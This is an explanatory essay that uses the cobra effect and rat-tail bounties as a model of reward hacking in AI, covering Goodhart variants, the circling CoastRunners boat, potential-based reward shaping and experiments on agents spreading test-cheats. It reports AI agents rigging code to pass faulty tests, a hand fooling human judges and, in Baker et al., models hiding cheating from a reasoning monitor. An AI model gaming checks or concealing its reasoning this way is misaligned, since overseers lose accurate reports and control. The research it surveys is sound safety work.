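The third claim can hold even though the extra gas never reached the air, just as the cobras that breeders killed never reached the wild. Unlike a cash bounty, a carbon credit can be used by its buyer to pollute. Suppose a plant normally releases 10 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. It raises its output to 30 tonnes, destroys all of it and sells credits for 351,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Only 117,000 tonnes of that is a real reduction. If the buyers use every credit to emit more than they otherwise could, total emissions are 234,000 tonnes higher than they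 would have been without the scheme.

As a partial safeguard against this, the treaty required Russia to give up part of its national emissions allowance for every credit it issued. That would have forced cuts elsewhere in the country if Russia had no allowance to spare, but it had far more than it needed, so the safeguard had little effect.

Limiting how much gas can earn credits, based on what a plant produced before the scheme, removes the reason to make more. This is practical for a factory with production records, but officials in Hanoi had no comparable record for each person who brought in rat tails.

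## The story as a model of proxy gaming in AI

Developers who train AI systems have much the same problem as the officials who paid for rat tails. They often can't measure what they want directly, so they write a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score doesn't fully match the goal, the system can score well while doing the job badly. AI researchers call this proxy gaming or reward hacking, and some explain it with stories about pest bounties.

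### A formal model of the cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, turned the cobra story into a small formal model. They distinguish four ways in which Goodhart's law can operate:

- Regressional: high scores are partly measurement error, so choosing by score also selects for error.
- Extremal: the relationship held under ordinary conditions but fails at extreme values of the proxy.
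- Causal: the person in charge breaks the link by intervening, like a planner who builds so many windmills that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals breaks the link.

Manheim and Garrabrant put the cobra effect in the adversarial group. Their model has a regulator, who sets an incentive, and an agent, who responds to it. In a "normal cobra effect", the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's goal, and the agent then raises the metric through a cause that the regulator had ignored:

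G_AR = G_A0 + M_R

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Delhi story |
|---|---|---|
| G_A0 | The agent's goal before the incentive | What residents already wanted, such as an income and safety from snakes |
| M_R | The regulator's metric | The number of skins handed in |
| G_AR | The agent's goal after the incentive | The same wants, plus skins |
| Y | A cause of the metric that the regulator ignored | Breeding |

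The officials' goal of fewer wild cobras does not appear in the formula. Y stayed at zero until the bounty gave residents a reason to change it.

Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which they call "supposed", with more cobras at the end than at the start. Their model requires only that the metric stops tracking the goal, not that the number of cobras rises, and it has no term for snakes released by breeders. It is also broader than the usual meaning of the cobra effect, because it covers people in Hanoi who cut the tails off live rats without producing extra rats.

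The same formula describes what they call a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects among things that already exist. Suppose a bounty pays as much for a hatchling as for an adult cobra. Hunters who concentrate on hatchlings don't breed snakes or tamper with anything, but the count rises much faster than the danger falls. An inspector looking for snake farms would find none, so the officials would have to pay by size instead.

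An AI system can also raise its score through a cause its designers ignored. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down. Y here is the block's orientation, which the designers had treated as fixed. One term of the formula also drops out, because a system trained from scratch has no earlier wants. A Delhi resident, by contrast, might decide against keeping cobras near the children however much the bounty paid.

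### Hendrycks and the rats of Hanoi

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use Hanoi instead of Delhi as their example in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They write that residents cut off rats' tails and left the animals alive, "perhaps to increase the future supply". They don't mention rat farms or claim that the number of rats rose. They argue that more intelligent AI systems will be better at finding such loopholes, and that a very powerful system pursuing a flawed objective could be catastrophic.

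Some of their other examples work differently. In one, software used patients' recent healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. More money was spent on white patients than on black patients with the same needs, so the software underestimated how ill black patients were. The measure went wrong without anyone gaming it, because costs were a bad proxy from the start. A rat's tail was a reasonable proxy until people learned they would be paid for it.

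The website of Hendrycks's 2024 textbook makes a stronger claim about Hanoi. An answer to a review question in *Robustness* states that tail-cutting increased the rat population over time, and that the proxy (tails collected) and the goal (fewer rats) became "inversely related".

The evidence doesn't support this. There is no count of live rats to compare with the number of tails, and freeing a captured rat leaves the population no larger than it was before the capture.

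Even if records showed that the number of tails turned in rose along with the number of rats, that would be weak evidence that the bounty backfired. Hunters catch more rats when there are more rats to catch, so honest hunting would produce the same pattern.

### The boat that went in circles

The best-known AI example in this literature comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which OpenAI researchers described training a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced.

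The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average.

This is a clear case of a count that stopped tracking the goal, but it is an imperfect match for the cobra story. In the story, people bred the cobras they were paid for, whereas here the game, not the boat, replaced the targets. The targets also weren't a problem that anyone wanted to reduce.

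Developers no longer find such behaviour very surprising. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about reward hacking, says that experienced researchers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. It recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

### Charging for creation

An older experiment fits the story better. Klassen's 2016 lecture on reward design, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of training a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the system for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each lap, it moved away from the goal without penalty and was then rewarded for moving back towards it.

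In Klassen's simplified version, each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. With no time limit, the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

A cobra bounty likewise rewards people for repeatedly breeding and killing cobras, because it pays for each cobra killed without charging for each one bred.

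Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without creating such cycles. The designer gives every state of the world a number, its potential Φ, and pays for the change in potential. When the system moves from state s to state s', the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the payments along any route add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, because the intermediate potentials cancel. The payments therefore add up to zero on a route that returns to its starting point. In Klassen's example, this means charging 3 points for each move back, so that a round trip costs 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

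For the cobras, let Φ be minus the number of living cobras. Killing one of 1,000 wild cobras raises Φ from −1,000 to −999 and earns 1. Breeding one lowers Φ from −1,000 to −1,001 and costs 1, and killing that snake earns the 1 back. Breeding a cobra and then killing it therefore earns nothing, and the breeder still has to feed it.

In the invented Delhi example, hunters killed 100 wild cobras, and breeders raised 700, of which they killed 400 and released 300. An ordinary bounty of 8 coins would have cost the treasury 4,000 coins. If the officials paid 8 coins for each unit of Φ instead, the hunters would earn 800, while the breeders would earn nothing for the 400 snakes they killed and owe 2,400 for the 300 they released. The treasury would collect a net 1,600 coins, as it should when the city ends up with 200 more cobras.

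However, this requires someone to count every cobra, including the ones in people's back yards. If the officials could do that, they would never have needed skins. They would also need to know who bred each snake to charge the right person. A simulation avoids both difficulties because the program always records where the bicycle is and has only one rider to penalize. An AI system that works on real software is more like Delhi, since nobody has a complete count of the bugs in a large program.

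Ng and colleagues' theorem is also narrower than the cobra example suggests. It guarantees that hints added to a reward that already expresses the goal don't change which behaviour is best. When γ = 1, it assumes that every run ends in the same final state, so the hints add the same total whatever the system does. But the officials in Delhi would want the final number of cobras to affect what people earn. They would be using the formula for the hints, in which intermediate changes cancel out, as the payment itself.

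The same limit applies to the boat. Krakovna and colleagues attribute its circling to extra rewards that were not based on a potential. But according to OpenAI, the target points were the score itself, and the game did not directly reward progress. A designer who removed the gain from circling would still have had to add a reward for finishing.

When developers can't measure the outcome they want, they can ask people to judge the results. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Human judgment is still a proxy, though usually a better one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the object.

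### Breeders know the price

A breeder in Delhi raises snakes because they know a skin earns money, whereas the boat didn't need to know what a point was. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system need not end up wanting reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about it.

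This argument is about motives and doesn't make proxy gaming any less likely. If circling scores well, training strengthens it, whatever the designer intended and whether or not the system has any concept of a score.

The last part of the cobra story is a poor model of AI. The breeders stop breeding when officials cancel the bounty, because they were doing it for the money. An AI system usually stops receiving rewards when its training ends, but it continues the behaviour it has learned. The boat would keep circling even if no one kept score, so a developer who wants different behaviour has to retrain the system or restrict what it can do.

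Turner's argument is weaker for language models. They learn from huge amounts of text before any reinforcement, so they may already have ideas about rewards and tests that training can strengthen. Turner acknowledged that he had not yet analysed this case. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can make a model chase a visible payoff, such as a balance or a score, and neglect the real task, even in kinds of task it wasn't trained on. Such a model is much more like a breeder who watches the price. Their result doesn't show that training usually produces this behaviour.

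### When one agent finds the trick

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents copy one another's cheating, much as Levitt imagined copying a neighbour who bred cobras. The agents were language models that could read files, write code and run tests. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, each a working session of one of six commercial models.

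Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing special code for particular test inputs and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

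Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence offered no payment and didn't suggest cheating, but like the announcement of a bounty, it told agents what would be counted.

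Seeing a teammate's cheat had a larger effect. The figures below come from three separate experiments with the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw in the record | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but 1 of 172 | 34% |

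Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. The cheat also shows the agent a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied one that the reviewer had rejected. A neighbour's cobra farm would provide both permission and a method. If rejected cheats spread too, a clerk who turns away farmed snakes in front of a queue may give some people in it the idea of farming cobras.

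Vaid also set up 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. No labels showed whether a submission had been accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% on the first problem to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

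The habit didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated. The models' weights stayed fixed, so these experiments show how agents respond to what they read, whereas Turner's argument is about what training strengthens.

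Models also differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A capable model can therefore recognise a loophole and leave it alone, which qualifies the worry that more intelligent systems will game their proxies more. But this evidence is not enough to credit one company's training, because Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

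Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often one would appear without help, though evidently one can. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which found a way to fool the automatic checker. The fraudulent proofs went into a shared library, where other agents found them.

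Penalising models for cheating can also go wrong. Vaid summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. Turner's account fits this result well, because training strengthened whatever got past the monitor.

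### Creating a problem to solve it

All of these agents made bad code look good, much as people in Hanoi handed in tails without killing rats. None of them created a problem in order to be rewarded for solving it, which is what people remember from the cobra story.

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of an AI system deliberately creating a problem to be rewarded for solving it. The usual example is a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for collecting dust and tips dirt onto the floor to sweep it up again, as in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits: superficial features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment around it. The typical patterns it lists include flattery, fabricated reasoning and rewritten tests, but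 not manufactured problems.

The 1998 bicycle-riding agent comes closest to the snake breeders in the story. It repeatedly rode away from its goal and then earned rewards for riding back toward it, though nothing suggests that it planned this.

Some developers now reward a system for creating problems. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent plants bugs in software and another learns to fix them. The first agent gets the most reward for bugs that the second can fix only occasionally. This isn't proxy gaming, because the developers want the bugs as training material. A single agent could game its reward by planting bugs, as people bred cobras in the story, if developers rewarded it for each bug it fixed and didn't check where the bugs had come from.
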